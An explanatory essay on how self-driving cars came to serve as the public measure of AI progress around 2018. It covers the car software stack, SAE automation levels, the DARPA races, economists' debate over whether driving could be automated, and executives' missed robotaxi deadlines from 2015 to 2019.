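# How self-driving cars became the public measure of AI progress around 2018

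## What a bellwether is, and where self-driving cars stood in 2018

Self-driving cars are road vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving. Around 2018, many journalists and investors, and some researchers, judged the state of artificial intelligence (AI) by how well these cars could drive. *The Economist* took this connection for granted in an article that ran in the Star Tribune as *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019). The article called the cars "a flagship for the power of AI" and drew lessons from their delays about the limits of machine learning in general. Whether such an inference is sound depends on what we can expect of a bellwether.

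### Bellwethers and indicator fields

The word "bellwether" comes from shepherds' practice of hanging a bell on the wether (a castrated ram) that led the flock, so they could follow the flock by ear when it was out of sight. In the modern sense, a bellwether is a single case that people watch because they expect the rest to follow it. An indicator field is a bellwether for AI, a task area such as driving, translation or chess whose progress people use as evidence about AI progress in general. Driving was an indicator field in 2018 because people used it as one.

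A field is a good indicator of AI progress only if it is representative, meaning that its progress tracks progress in most other fields. Driving is representative if learning that driving software improved a great deal last year should raise someone's estimate of progress in translation, medical imaging and most other tasks.

A bellwether also has to move early enough to be useful. American political reporters watch certain counties because their results tend to match the national vote. Such a county helps forecasters if it finishes counting on election night, but not if it finishes a week later.

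A field is salient when it is easy to notice, picture and remember, and it can be salient without being representative or early. Driving was highly salient because most adults know from practice what a driver does, and a car with an empty driver's seat needs no explanation. Few outsiders had reason to notice an earlier success of the same technology, which Sacha Arnoud described in an early-2018 lecture at MIT, *Sacha Arnoud, Director of Engineering, Waymo*. Arnoud led perception work at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project. By 2012 Google had software in production that found and read house numbers in its street photographs. In many countries, he said, more than 95% of addresses had since gone onto Google's maps that way. This was a large practical advance in getting machines to interpret real street scenes, and it came years before anyone could hail a car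 without a driver.

### What was inside a self-driving car

The house-number software used deep learning, the dominant AI method since about 2012. A deep neural network performs simple calculations in many layers, each using the results of the one before, with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like, engineers supply labelled examples. A training program compares the network's output with each label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network also labels new pictures correctly, provided that they resemble those in the training set. Object recognition benefited early. Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018) credits deep networks with cutting the error rate of its pedestrian detection a hundredfold within months, but the post describes no test to support that figure.

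A self-driving car in 2018 was much more than a neural network. Waymo's first safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), divided driving into four questions that human drivers also have to answer: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next and what it should do.

Self-driving cars located themselves mostly with maps and lasers. Waymo made a three-dimensional map of an area's kerbs, lane markings, crosswalks and traffic lights before its cars drove there, and each car then compared its live sensor readings with the map. *Self-Driving Cars* (Badue, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the research, explains that satellite positioning alone was not enough because trees, tall buildings and tunnels disturb the signal. The usual solution was lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their return. One method from 2010 matched the brightness of the reflections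 against a stored map and located the car to within about 10 centimetres. Software built most of each map from the car's sensor data, but people usually had to mark crosswalks and traffic lights by hand.

Self-driving cars used deep learning mostly for perception, the task of identifying what was around the car. Cameras captured detail and colour but measured depth poorly. Lidar measured depth but captured little detail, and radar worked through rain and fog. The software combined their data into a list of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with their speeds and directions. A prediction component then estimated where each would go.

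Research cars still relied on older methods for much of deciding what to do. Badue and colleagues found in their survey that the cars commonly planned their paths with search algorithms from 1959 and 1968. To choose between behaviours such as keeping a lane or yielding, many used finite-state machines, sets of hand-written rules that move the car from one named state to another. The survey team's own car, built at a Brazilian university, used such rules at crosswalks, based on its speed, its distance from the stop line, how long the crosswalk had been clear, and whether it had passed the point where it could no longer stop. These rules are easy to inspect, but they work poorly under uncertainty and in busy city traffic, the drawback Badue and colleagues stress most.

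Waymo, the commercial leader, mixed the two approaches. In May 2018 it called perception "the most mature area for deep learning" and said it also used deep networks in prediction, planning and mapping. Its *Learning to Drive* (2018), a post from that December, describes the planner then on its cars as a combination of machine learning and explicit reasoning. So the common picture, in which deep learning handled perception and people wrote the rest of the software, was roughly right but oversimplified.

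Some researchers wanted learning to cover the whole path from sensor data to driving commands. *Autonomous Driving with Deep Learning* (2020), another survey, calls these systems end-to-end and contrasts them with modular systems like the one above. In 2016, engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia published a network that steered a car from camera images. Waymo tried something in between. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 60 days' worth of continuous expert driving. The network took in a bird's-eye drawing of the scene that the perception system had already produced, and it output a path for the car to follow.

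In simulation, a network trained only to copy the experts got stuck behind parked cars or hit them, because small errors took it into situations that the expert data did not contain. The team therefore distorted some of the recorded paths, so that the training data included near-misses and departures from the road, and added penalties for collisions. They then compared versions of the network on 20 variations of one scene, a parked car on a two-way street. The final version hit the car in 10% of them, while every other version hit it in about half. The final version also drove a real minivan on a private test track, but the team judged it "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches", the conventional planners it was supposed to replace.

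Self-driving cars were an imperfect measure of AI progress. When a car braked for no apparent reason in 2018, a network might have mislabelled a shadow, but the map might equally have been out of date, or the state machine might have had no rule for the situation. Successes could also mislead. Google's cars completed ten 100-mile routes through Northern California in 2010, on city streets and mountain roads, when by Arnoud's account deep learning was not yet fully available to industry. He attributed the years of development that followed to the gap between a demonstration and a product that is safe on public roads. He told the students that a team that is 90% done still has 90% to go. Because self-driving cars must be so reliable, they can stay in testing for years while the same methods already earn money in photo search.

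But part of the difficulty did come from deep learning. Waymo conceded in its December post that situations with little training data remained an open problem for the method, and such situations are common in driving. *The Economist* based its case on this point, citing a light aircraft that landed on a busy road in Washington state. This is the strongest reason to think that problems with self-driving cars implied problems for other uses of deep learning, which also meet cases unlike their training data. Neither Waymo nor *The Economist* quantified how much of the delay this weakness explained.

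### Levels of automation and the people in the car

"Self-driving" covered very different things in 2018. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out the standard vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018). It defines six levels of automation, based on how the work is divided between the system and the human.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
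|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Watches the road, ready to take over at any time | Cruise control combined with lane centring |
| 3 | Drives within set limits | Takes over when the system requests it | A feature for motorway traffic jams |
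| 4 | Drives within set limits and reaches a safe stop unaided | Nothing, inside those limits | A taxi confined to one district |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing | None in 2018 |

The levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at level 1 on the motorway and level 4 in a car park. They also describe the roles that designers expect the driver and the system to play, so a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver. SAE International avoided the term "driverless vehicle" because people widely misused it for cars that need a human for part of the trip.

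The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most for judging AI. A level 4 car can succeed because its operator chose sunny weather and wide streets and mapped every kerb. A level 5 car would have to drive without that help. Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, said in 2017 that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to level 5, according to Quartz's 2019 chronology of the technology.

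Drivers can trust a level 3 system too much to stay ready to take over. Waymo found this in 2012 when it tested a system that drove in one motorway lane and needed a human to step in at a moment's notice. The drivers stopped paying proper attention, which Waymo gives as part of its reason for aiming straight at level 4.

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. During development, companies put a safety driver behind the wheel, who is meant to take over when the system fails and has to stay alert through many uneventful hours. A disengagement is a moment in a road test when the system hands over control or the safety driver takes it. California collected disengagement counts from the companies that tested there, and the press often ranked companies by them, though a company can lower its disengagement rate by driving on easier streets. Waymo (2019) reported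 that its own rate had fallen during 2018 while its mileage in the state more than tripled, from 352,000 to 1.2 million miles, but it still argued for a wider set of measures.

An AI winter is a period when disappointment with AI reduces funding and interest in the field. Researchers usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. In 2018, a widely read essay took the troubles of self-driving cars as a sign that another was coming.

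### Who was testing, and with whom in the car

By then, carmakers, chipmakers, ride-hailing firms and start-ups were all developing self-driving cars, and several had publicly set dates for a finished product. Kartik Hosanagar, a Wharton professor, estimated late in 2017 that between 30 and 50 companies held licences to test in California, up from Google and a handful of others about five years earlier. His estimate appears in the World Economic Forum's *Why AI is tipping the scales in the development of self-driving cars*, an account of a conference panel. Another panelist, the co-founder of a Chinese self-driving company, said the United States and China were ahead of Germany and Japan because they led in AI.

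Most of the cars that carried the public had a safety driver. Quartz lists Aptiv, a car-parts supplier that gave its 25,000th automated ride in Las Vegas that year with the ride-hailing firm Lyft, and May Mobility, whose shuttles made their 10,000th trip in central Ohio. Uber had tested in Pittsburgh and the Phoenix area. Its customers could not request a self-driving car, but a senior engineer there recalled that some chased the test vehicles while calling for a ride, hoping to get one. In March 2018 one of Uber's cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber paused its programme.

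Waymo had gone furthest. In November 2017 it began running minivans with nobody in the driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, at first with its own staff as passengers. By May 2018 some members of the public had ridden in them, and the company claimed to be the only one in the world with such a fleet on public roads. According to Waymo's application to operate driverless vehicles, these cars stayed inside a defined area that it had already tested extensively, while a separate fleet continued to run with test drivers. Waymo's cars had covered four million miles on public roads by the start of 2018 and ten million by the end.

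In December 2018, Waymo opened a paid service, Waymo One, to approved users in part of the Phoenix area. The cars still had safety drivers when *The Economist* looked at the service the following autumn. Waymo had cars with an empty driver's seat, but its paid service was not yet a robotaxi service.

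## Driving as the example of what computers could not do, 2003–2014

In the early 2000s, well before any company promised a robotaxi, economists used driving as an example of work that computers could not do. When Google presented a self-driving car, other economists cited it to argue that claims about such limits were unreliable.

### The left turn

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why American employers came to want more college graduates as computers spread. The three economists asked which tasks computers take over from workers. They compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to holes punched in cards. Both machines carry out stored instructions that specify what to do in every case. They called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Much bookkeeping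 is routine in this sense, but steering a car through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque are not, because people do both without being able to state the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed in 1966 that we know more than we can tell, and he too used a driver's skill as an example.

In the economists' model, output Q depends on routine labour L_R, nonroutine labour L_N and computer capital C:

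Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

In this formula, computers only replace routine labour. When they get cheaper, firms buy more of them, and each nonroutine worker becomes more productive because there is more routine output to work with. The model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. It has no term for a computer that does nonroutine work, so a car that drove itself through a city would have been a problem for the theory.

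The economists hedged their claim. They wrote that programmers could not "at present" describe such tasks as rules, and that neural networks were under development but had played little part so far. In a footnote they added that engineers can often automate a manual task anyway by controlling the machine's environment.

Levy and Murnane took the example further in their 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*, which placed tasks on a spectrum. At one end were arithmetic and mortgage approvals, which a lender can largely reduce to a rule about credit scores. Driving was at the other end, as a task that depends on pattern recognition. A driver turning left against traffic has to take in oncoming cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, trees and perhaps a traffic policeman, and judge which of them is a hazard. They found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce this behaviour,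 and concluded that computers could not easily replace truck drivers.

### The DARPA races

The first big public test seemed to prove them right. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, and DARPA hoped a prize would attract new people to the problem. It later held two more races, with $2 million for each winner.

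| Race | Course | Vehicles in the final | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15, of which 2 withdrew | 0 | 7.4 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, of which 4 within ten hours | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| November 2007 | 55 to 60 miles in a mock town, with traffic | 11 | 6, of which 4 within six hours | About 14 mph on average |

DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) describes how each vehicle failed. The best, a Carnegie Mellon University Humvee, veered off a mountain switchback and got caught on a bank of earth. A football-sized rock stopped another, and a third flipped over on its first right-angle turn. The Humvee failed despite a lot of human help. Before the start, a Scientific American reporter watched 14 "route editors" use satellite images and terrain models to set its speed and direction metre by metre.

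DARPA counted more than 450 segments on American television news within three days of the race, and listed the publicity among its successes.

Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the 2005 race. Most of the vehicles could physically manage the terrain, so the race was mainly a contest between software systems. Stanley's lasers detected which ground just ahead was safe to drive on. During the drive, the software used those readings as labels to train a model to recognize safe ground in camera images, so nobody had to write rules for what a desert track looks like. The model could then assess terrain beyond the lasers' range.

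In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) predicted that the success of this learning-based approach would affect other areas of machine learning "immediately and in the future", though it did not name those areas. This is an early case of officials treating driving as an indicator of wider progress.

The 2005 desert race had no traffic, so it did not test the left turn. The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on a disused air base in California, where the robots shared the roads with 30 cars driven by professionals. They had to merge, park, take their turn at four-way stops and turn left across oncoming traffic. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won. The Engineer's *Boss wins the race* reports that the cars from Cornell and MIT finished outside the six-hour limit.

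Cornell's and MIT's cars also collided with each other. According to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007), Cornell's car had stopped in the road, and MIT's car classified it as a stationary object and began to pass. Then Cornell's car started moving again.

DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said the races had dispelled the notion that a car could not drive itself in city traffic. But the teams' consensus in 2007 was that the technology would reach farming, mining and space exploration within a few years, while fully autonomous cars for consumers were probably at least a decade away. Chris Urmson, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who later joined Google's project, explained some of the reasons to Washington Technology in *Pedal to the metal* (2008). He said robots could stay in a lane easily enough but had trouble in dense traffic, where drivers use eye contact and gestures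 to let each other in. Traffic lights were difficult too.

### Google's car as proof

Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's racing team, announced Google's self-driving car in October 2010. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, a Memex blog post by the columnist John Naughton, quotes a New Yorker account of the targets Google's founders set. The team first had to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, which took less than a year. It then had to complete ten 100-mile routes through Northern California, which took a year and a half. An attempt did not count if the person behind the wheel took over or touched the brake even once.

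Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two MIT researchers, used this car as the first example in a larger argument. In 2011 they published a book about workers and automation and a related article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*. In the article they set Levy and Murnane's left-turn passage beside Google's announcement six years later, and called the contrast a clear illustration of the growth in computing power. That explanation is doubtful, because Stanley had won in 2005 with six modest computers in its boot, and the later cars also gained from better software, sensors and maps.

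They rode in the car for *The Second Machine Age* (2014), which returned to the subject. According to a review in Prospect, they argued that robotics and AI had been "laughably bad" until a few years earlier and had then suddenly become very good. The car was one of several examples, along with Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!*, and Baxter, a factory robot that workers train by moving its arms.

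Google's car persuaded people who had shared the old assumption. Naughton admitted that ten years earlier he would have said confidently that computers could not drive safely in a crowded city. He said the car refuted Levy and Murnane's conjecture, and he saw it as a sign that people urgently needed to revise their ideas about machines. He did not expect such cars on the roads any time soon.

He had good reason to be cautious. By then Google's cars had driven more than half a million miles without causing an accident, about twice the distance an average American drives before a crash, but a human had always been there to take over. Thrun estimated that on its own the car could drive only about 50,000 miles of motorway without a major mistake. Not every major mistake causes a crash, so this estimate is not directly comparable with the accident record, but he considered the risk too high for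 the public. The cars also had trouble in rain, when laser pulses bounced off shiny surfaces.

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford academics, estimated in September 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation within about two decades. The high-risk group included chauffeurs, although nine years earlier Levy and Murnane had used truck driving as an example of work computers could not do. It also included credit analysts, cooks and estate agents, and a car's ability to turn left is little evidence that computers could do those jobs. Frey and Osborne judged a job safer the more it required perception and manipulation, creativity or social skill. The Prospect reviewer called this model crude.

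Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, had a different objection. He thought driverless cars were minor compared with the invention of the car itself, so even one that worked perfectly would be weak evidence about economic growth. American productivity had grown by 2.36% a year from 1891 to 1972, but by only 1.59% a year in the four decades after that, despite computers.

### Autor's reply

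Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, accepted that computers had moved into driving, which people had considered off limits to them only a few years earlier. But he argued that engineers had achieved this largely by simplifying the car's surroundings, a method he called environmental control. Amazon's warehouse robots, for instance, carry whole shelves across a level floor to human workers, who still pick out the goods by hand. Even an ordinary car depends on environmental control because it needs smooth pavement. Americans have covered an area about the size of Ohio with hard surfaces, mostly for roads and car parks.

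Autor argued that Google's car depended in the same way on its hand-marked maps. When the road differed from the map in a basic way, because of an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic, the car signalled for its human operator to take over. Autor likened it to "a train running on invisible tracks". Levy and Murnane's left-turn example had also included a traffic policeman, and ten years later the car still could not handle one on its own.

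The 2003 footnote had already allowed for controlled environments, so Autor was not inventing an excuse after the fact. The racing teams had used the same method. In 2007 DARPA gave them a map file of the course two days before the race, and they could add detail to it by hand from an aerial photograph.

The comparison with a train goes too far, though. A map can record the kerbs and traffic lights at a junction, but not the oncoming cars, which are much of what makes a left turn hard. Autor himself wrote that the car braked and steered around other vehicles and pedestrians in real time. The car could not drive on an unfamiliar road without preparation, but its software still had to solve part of the problem that Levy and Murnane had described.

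Autor treated machine learning and environmental control as separate ways to automate tasks whose rules nobody knows. He found the results of machine learning inconsistent. He reported that some researchers expected it to match people as data and computing power grew, while others suspected that it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. Self-driving cars combined learning with maps, so they were a less pure example of environmental control than he suggested.

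His economic evidence bears more directly on Brynjolfsson and McAfee's wider claim. He reasoned that if machines had begun to replace skilled workers on a large scale, firms should have been spending heavily on computers. Instead, American investment in information-processing equipment and software had fallen from almost 5% of GDP in 2000 to 3.5% in early 2014, about its 1995 level. This counts against the idea that the change had already happened, but it is weaker evidence against Brynjolfsson and McAfee's forecast that most of the change was still to come.

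### What one broken limit can show

Susskind's *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018) argued, against Autor, that economists who analyse work task by task had often underestimated machines. Driving is his first example. The 2003 paper had also classed legal writing and medical diagnosis as beyond computers. In 2013 Autor and a co-author said the same of taking orders in restaurants, and later that year two American chains announced that they were installing 100,000 tablets for customers to order and pay. In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another task computers could not do, and an app for that came out the same year.

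Susskind blamed the assumption that a machine must follow the same rules as a person. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, won one game with a move that expert players had long considered awful. If a machine can find its own rules, it matters much less whether drivers can explain the rules they follow. Google's car fits this account quite well, because it measured distances with lasers instead of judging them by eye. When the car slowed on a dark country road, a Google engineer riding in it suspected a bug until he noticed a deer walking along the shoulder.

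Some of Susskind's examples are weaker than they look. He writes that a type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper. That fits the desert race of 2005, but the paper was about city traffic, so the 2007 race is a better match. In a footnote he concedes that the early cars had a low level of autonomy. The restaurant tablets arguably support Autor, because the chains had customers enter their own orders instead of building a machine that takes orders as a waiter does. Susskind also lists forecasts that failed without counting those that held, so his examples cannot show how often economists were wrong.

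Levy and Murnane argued that nobody can write down the rules for a left turn, and that a computer therefore cannot easily make one. Stanley and its successors showed that the conclusion does not follow. This removes the same reason for doubt about every other task that people perform without knowing the rules. The retelling overstates the result, however, because neither the 2003 paper nor the 2004 book had said that computers would never drive.

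Removing a reason to think computers can't do a task does not show how long automating it will take. The 2003 paper put city driving and reading handwriting in the same class for the same reason. Google's house-number reader, which did something close to reading handwriting, was already in production by 2012, while the company's cars still needed a human ready to take over. Progress could therefore differ greatly even between two tasks in the same class, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee could not use the car to predict when cooks or credit analysts would face competition from machines.

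Early progress in driving did not predict later progress either. The best distance in the desert rose from 7.4 to 132 miles in 19 months, and two years later the robots were handling traffic. The racing teams' guess that driverless cars were at least a decade away was better than extending that trend, which would have put them in showrooms within a few years. Waymo did not run cars with empty driver's seats in Phoenix until ten years after the Urban Challenge, and even then nobody could buy a car that drove itself everywhere. By then, several executives had promised one by dates that were close or had already passed.

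## The dates that executives promised, 2015–2019

Elon Musk, who runs the electric carmaker Tesla, repeatedly set dates for self-driving cars. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* lists about ten of his forecasts between 2013 and early 2019. In June 2015, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would achieve full self-driving within three years. In October 2016, the company announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. According to The Drive, Musk told reporters that this hardware was capable of level 5. He also promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

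In April 2019, at an event called Autonomy Day, Musk told investors that Tesla's software would be "feature complete" that year. He later explained that this meant the car could drive from the owner's garage to work without help while a human still watched, according to CleanTechnica's *Timestamped Summary Of Tesla Shareholder Meeting* (2019). Under his timetable, people in the car would no longer need to look out of the window by the second quarter of 2020. He expected some regulators to approve by the end of that year, and he said Tesla would "for sure" have over a million robotaxis on the road.

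Most other executives promised fleets of taxis. Mark Fields, Ford's chief executive, set the date of 2021 in a press release that Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprinted. A month later John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing firm Lyft, forecast in his essay *Lyft Co-Founder* that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Krisher (2016) reported in *Exec* that Lyft was then testing self-driving cars with General Motors (GM) in San Francisco and Phoenix. GM gave a date of 2019 at an investor event that Sage and Lienert (2017) covered for Reuters in *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in U.S. cities in 2019*.

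Waymo gave vaguer dates but more specific numbers of cars. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) said the company would add up to 20,000 Jaguar I-PACEs "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day. Fortune (2018) reported that these cars would join the driverless fleet from 2020. In May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that it would supply up to 62,000 more minivans but gave no completion date.

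Several writers later checked these promises against the results. In *Elon Musk Promised 1 Million Tesla Robotaxis by the End of 2020*, Shaw (2020) checked that December whether the robotaxis had arrived, and Gizmodo Australia reviewed a wider set of forecasts in 2021. Pushing Pixels' blog post *Hindsight 2021* (2021) compared Zimmer's essay with the announcement that Lyft was selling its self-driving division. The Los Angeles Times (2019) described what Waymo was operating at the start of 2019, and The Auto Channel's *GM Delays Launch Of Self-Driving Cruise* (2019) reprinted the post in which GM's self-driving unit, Cruise, gave up its date. In *Driving across the uncanny valley*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2020), assessed Waymo's and GM's progress as of February 2020.

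| Speaker and date | Promise | Due | What existed then | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, June 2015 | Full self-driving, with no limits on area stated | June 2018 | Driver assistance at level 2 | Dennin; John Q |
| Wang Jin, Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | None on sale; Baidu was testing level 4 cars in 2021 | Gizmodo Australia |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 cars without steering wheels, in high volume, for ride-hailing | 2021 | No such service when Gizmodo Australia checked that year | Electrek; Gizmodo Australia |
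| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | September 2021 | Lyft had agreed in April to sell its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary | Zimmer; Pushing Pixels |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without human help | End of 2017 | No such drive, and still none in December 2020 | Dennin; Shaw |
| Honda, 2017 | A level 3 car on the market | 2020 | The car came out in March 2021 | Gizmodo Australia |
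| Dan Ammann, GM, November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense American cities | 2019 | A ride service for Cruise's own employees, as of July | Sage and Lienert; The Auto Channel |
| Waymo, from November 2017 | A driverless ride service near Phoenix | End of 2018 | A service for about 400 test families, with a driver in every van | Los Angeles Times |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars | Joining the fleet from 2020 | A small service without drivers in the Phoenix suburbs, early in 2020 | Waymo; Fortune; John Q |
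| Fiat Chrysler and Waymo, May 2018 | Up to 62,000 more minivans | None given | No date to check | Fortune |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | None by mid-December | Dennin; Shaw |

None of the companies delivered on time. Honda, which made the most modest promise in the table, came closest and was about three months late. Waymo's orders are hard to score because "up to 20,000" sets a maximum but no minimum. The table lists promises that journalists found worth revisiting, so it can't show how often car executives miss their dates in general.

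### General Motors and the year 2019

Ammann, then GM's president, made the promise on a call with investors on 30 November 2017. Sage and Lienert reported that GM planned to launch fully autonomous taxis commercially in multiple dense urban areas in 2019. Ammann himself was more careful, saying that "if we continue on our current rate of change" the company would be "ready to deploy" the technology on a large scale, in the most complex environments, in 2019. He added that when the driver left the car would depend on safety.

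The Reuters headline described this as a planned "large-scale launch", which was a fair description of the plan GM presented but left out Ammann's condition. In January 2018 GM asked the federal government for permission to put a car without a steering wheel or pedals on the road the following year. The Associated Press headline *GM says it's mass-producing self-driving vehicles without steering wheels, pedals* (2018) went further than the article, in which a spokesman said that GM was testing the first of the cars and would not announce how many it would make.

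Headlines also greatly overstated other companies' promises. Ford had announced its "intent" to put level 4 cars into a ride service, and had said that sales to individuals would come later. Government Technology's *Ford* reported this as "We Will Mass-Produce Fully Driverless Cars by 2021", and Pinsent Masons' *Ford targets 2021 for delivering driverless cars for the mass market* made the planned taxis sound like cars for ordinary buyers. Government Technology's *AV Arms Race* reported that Waymo was adding 62,000 minivans "this year", when its whole fleet had recently numbered 600.

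GM withdrew its date in stages. In April 2019 its chief executive, Mary Barra, declined to repeat the goal of launching that year, according to *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (White, 2019). On 24 July Ammann, who by then ran Cruise, wrote that the company needed many more test miles, which would delay the driverless service past the end of the year. He gave no new date.

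On a strict reading, the promise required paying customers, cars with no human driver, more than one dense city, and a large fleet by 31 December 2019. Cruise did not fulfil it. The company had a ride service for its staff and tested mainly in San Francisco.

On a lenient reading, Ammann's sentence may not have been false, because progress may have slowed after November 2017 and left his "if" condition unmet. But Reuters' account gives no measure of the "rate of change", so outsiders could not have checked the condition. Read this way, the promise could never have failed, and it gave investors no information.

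GM also missed its target if it promised only to be ready to open a service, because Ammann wrote in July that Cruise still needed the extra miles to reach the performance and safety validation required for a driverless service. Slow regulators do not explain the delay. The federal road safety agency published GM's petition only in March 2019, over a year after GM announced it, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, but the petition concerned the car without manual controls. Ammann told Bloomberg that Cruise would first use a car similar to the Chevrolet Bolts it was already testing, and he blamed the delay on testing and validation.

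### Why dated promises drew attention to driving

Outsiders had no good way to judge how well Cruise's software handled a double-parked car, which had given it trouble when reporters rode along in 2017. But anyone could check at the end of 2019 whether driverless taxis were working in San Francisco. Journalists knew from the date when to look, and they could report a miss without technical knowledge. Photo search also improved in those years, but it had no deadline for reporters to check.

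GM executives also estimated how much money self-driving cars could make. Ammann told investors that one self-driving car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with the roughly $30,000 GM collected for an ordinary vehicle. GM's finance chief, Chuck Stevens, said robotaxis could become a bigger business than the company's existing one. He hoped to cut the cost of a ride from about $2.50 a mile to below $1 by 2025, with profit margins of 20 to 30%. GM had bought Cruise in 2016 for an estimated $1 billion, and by July 2019 investors valued it at $19 billion, which gave them reason to care whether the cars were on schedule.

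Shareholders in the parent companies seem to have cared less. GM's shares were down 1.7% on the afternoon of the 2017 announcement and fell by at most 0.6% in early trading on the day Cruise gave up the date. Ford's fell about 0.7% on the day of its promise. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence, but GM still earned its profits from trucks and sport utility vehicles. The promised dates mattered most directly to the value of the self-driving units.

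A missed date is also a poor measure of technical progress, because it can result from slow engineering, a reckless forecast or both. Waymo failed to open a driverless service by the end of 2018, but a year earlier it had sent cars onto public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat.

### What the speakers stood to gain, and what they may have believed

Tesla's position shows the incentives most clearly. Autonomy Day took place two days before the company reported its quarterly results, and *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019) described growing doubts about whether Tesla could meet its production goals and make money.

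Tesla was also selling Full Self-Driving as a prepaid option before the software was finished. A distant date would have made the option harder to sell. In its 2016 announcement, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016), Tesla said that the cars already had the hardware and would receive new abilities by over-the-air update. At first, cars with the new hardware lacked some features that older Teslas had, including automatic emergency braking.

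By 2019 Musk was presenting the cars as an investment. Owners would be able to send them out as taxis, with Tesla keeping 20 to 30% of the revenue, and the company estimated that each car would make a gross profit of $30,000 a year. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) quotes Musk on the source of some of his figures: "We just randomly threw some numbers on there." In June he told shareholders that cars able to work as robotaxis would become much more valuable while other cars lost their value.

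Musk's wording at that June meeting was weaker than in April. According to Highways Magazine's *Elon Musk ‘downplays’ his claims of a 2020 robotaxi fleet* (2019), he now promised a million cars "capable of self-driving" and said Tesla would still need regulatory approval. This was much harder to check than a promise of robotaxis carrying passengers, because only Tesla could say whether a parked car would be able to drive itself after a future update.

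Companies also wanted engineers. Ford announced its 2021 date together with a plan to double its staff in Palo Alto, and Cruise grew from about 40 people in 2016 to 1,500 in 2019. No executive admitted to choosing a date to help with recruiting, but an engineer with several offers would probably prefer a company that expected to ship a product soon. Rivals' announcements added pressure. A week before GM's investor event, Uber said it would buy up to 24,000 self-driving cars from Volvo, and CDRinfo noted that Fiat Chrysler's order came on the day the Japanese investor SoftBank put $2.25 billion into GM's self-driving unit.

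Still, many of the speakers may well have meant what they said. According to SupplyChainBrain, GM was extrapolating from the "exponential levels of improvement" it had seen over the previous 18 months. Ford gave a technical reason for its plan, much like Waymo's. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that Ford's engineers also could not keep drivers ready to take over, so the company decided to remove the driver. Fields even said that Ford was "not in a race to be first", according to *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021* (Sage and Lienert, 2016).

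People with less to gain than the executives were also too optimistic. In 2016 the news site Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, a figure that included partly autonomous cars. Quiggin conceded in his 2020 post that his own optimistic predictions had been wrong. These errors suggest that the optimism was sincere and widespread, though executives' promises had presumably helped to spread it.

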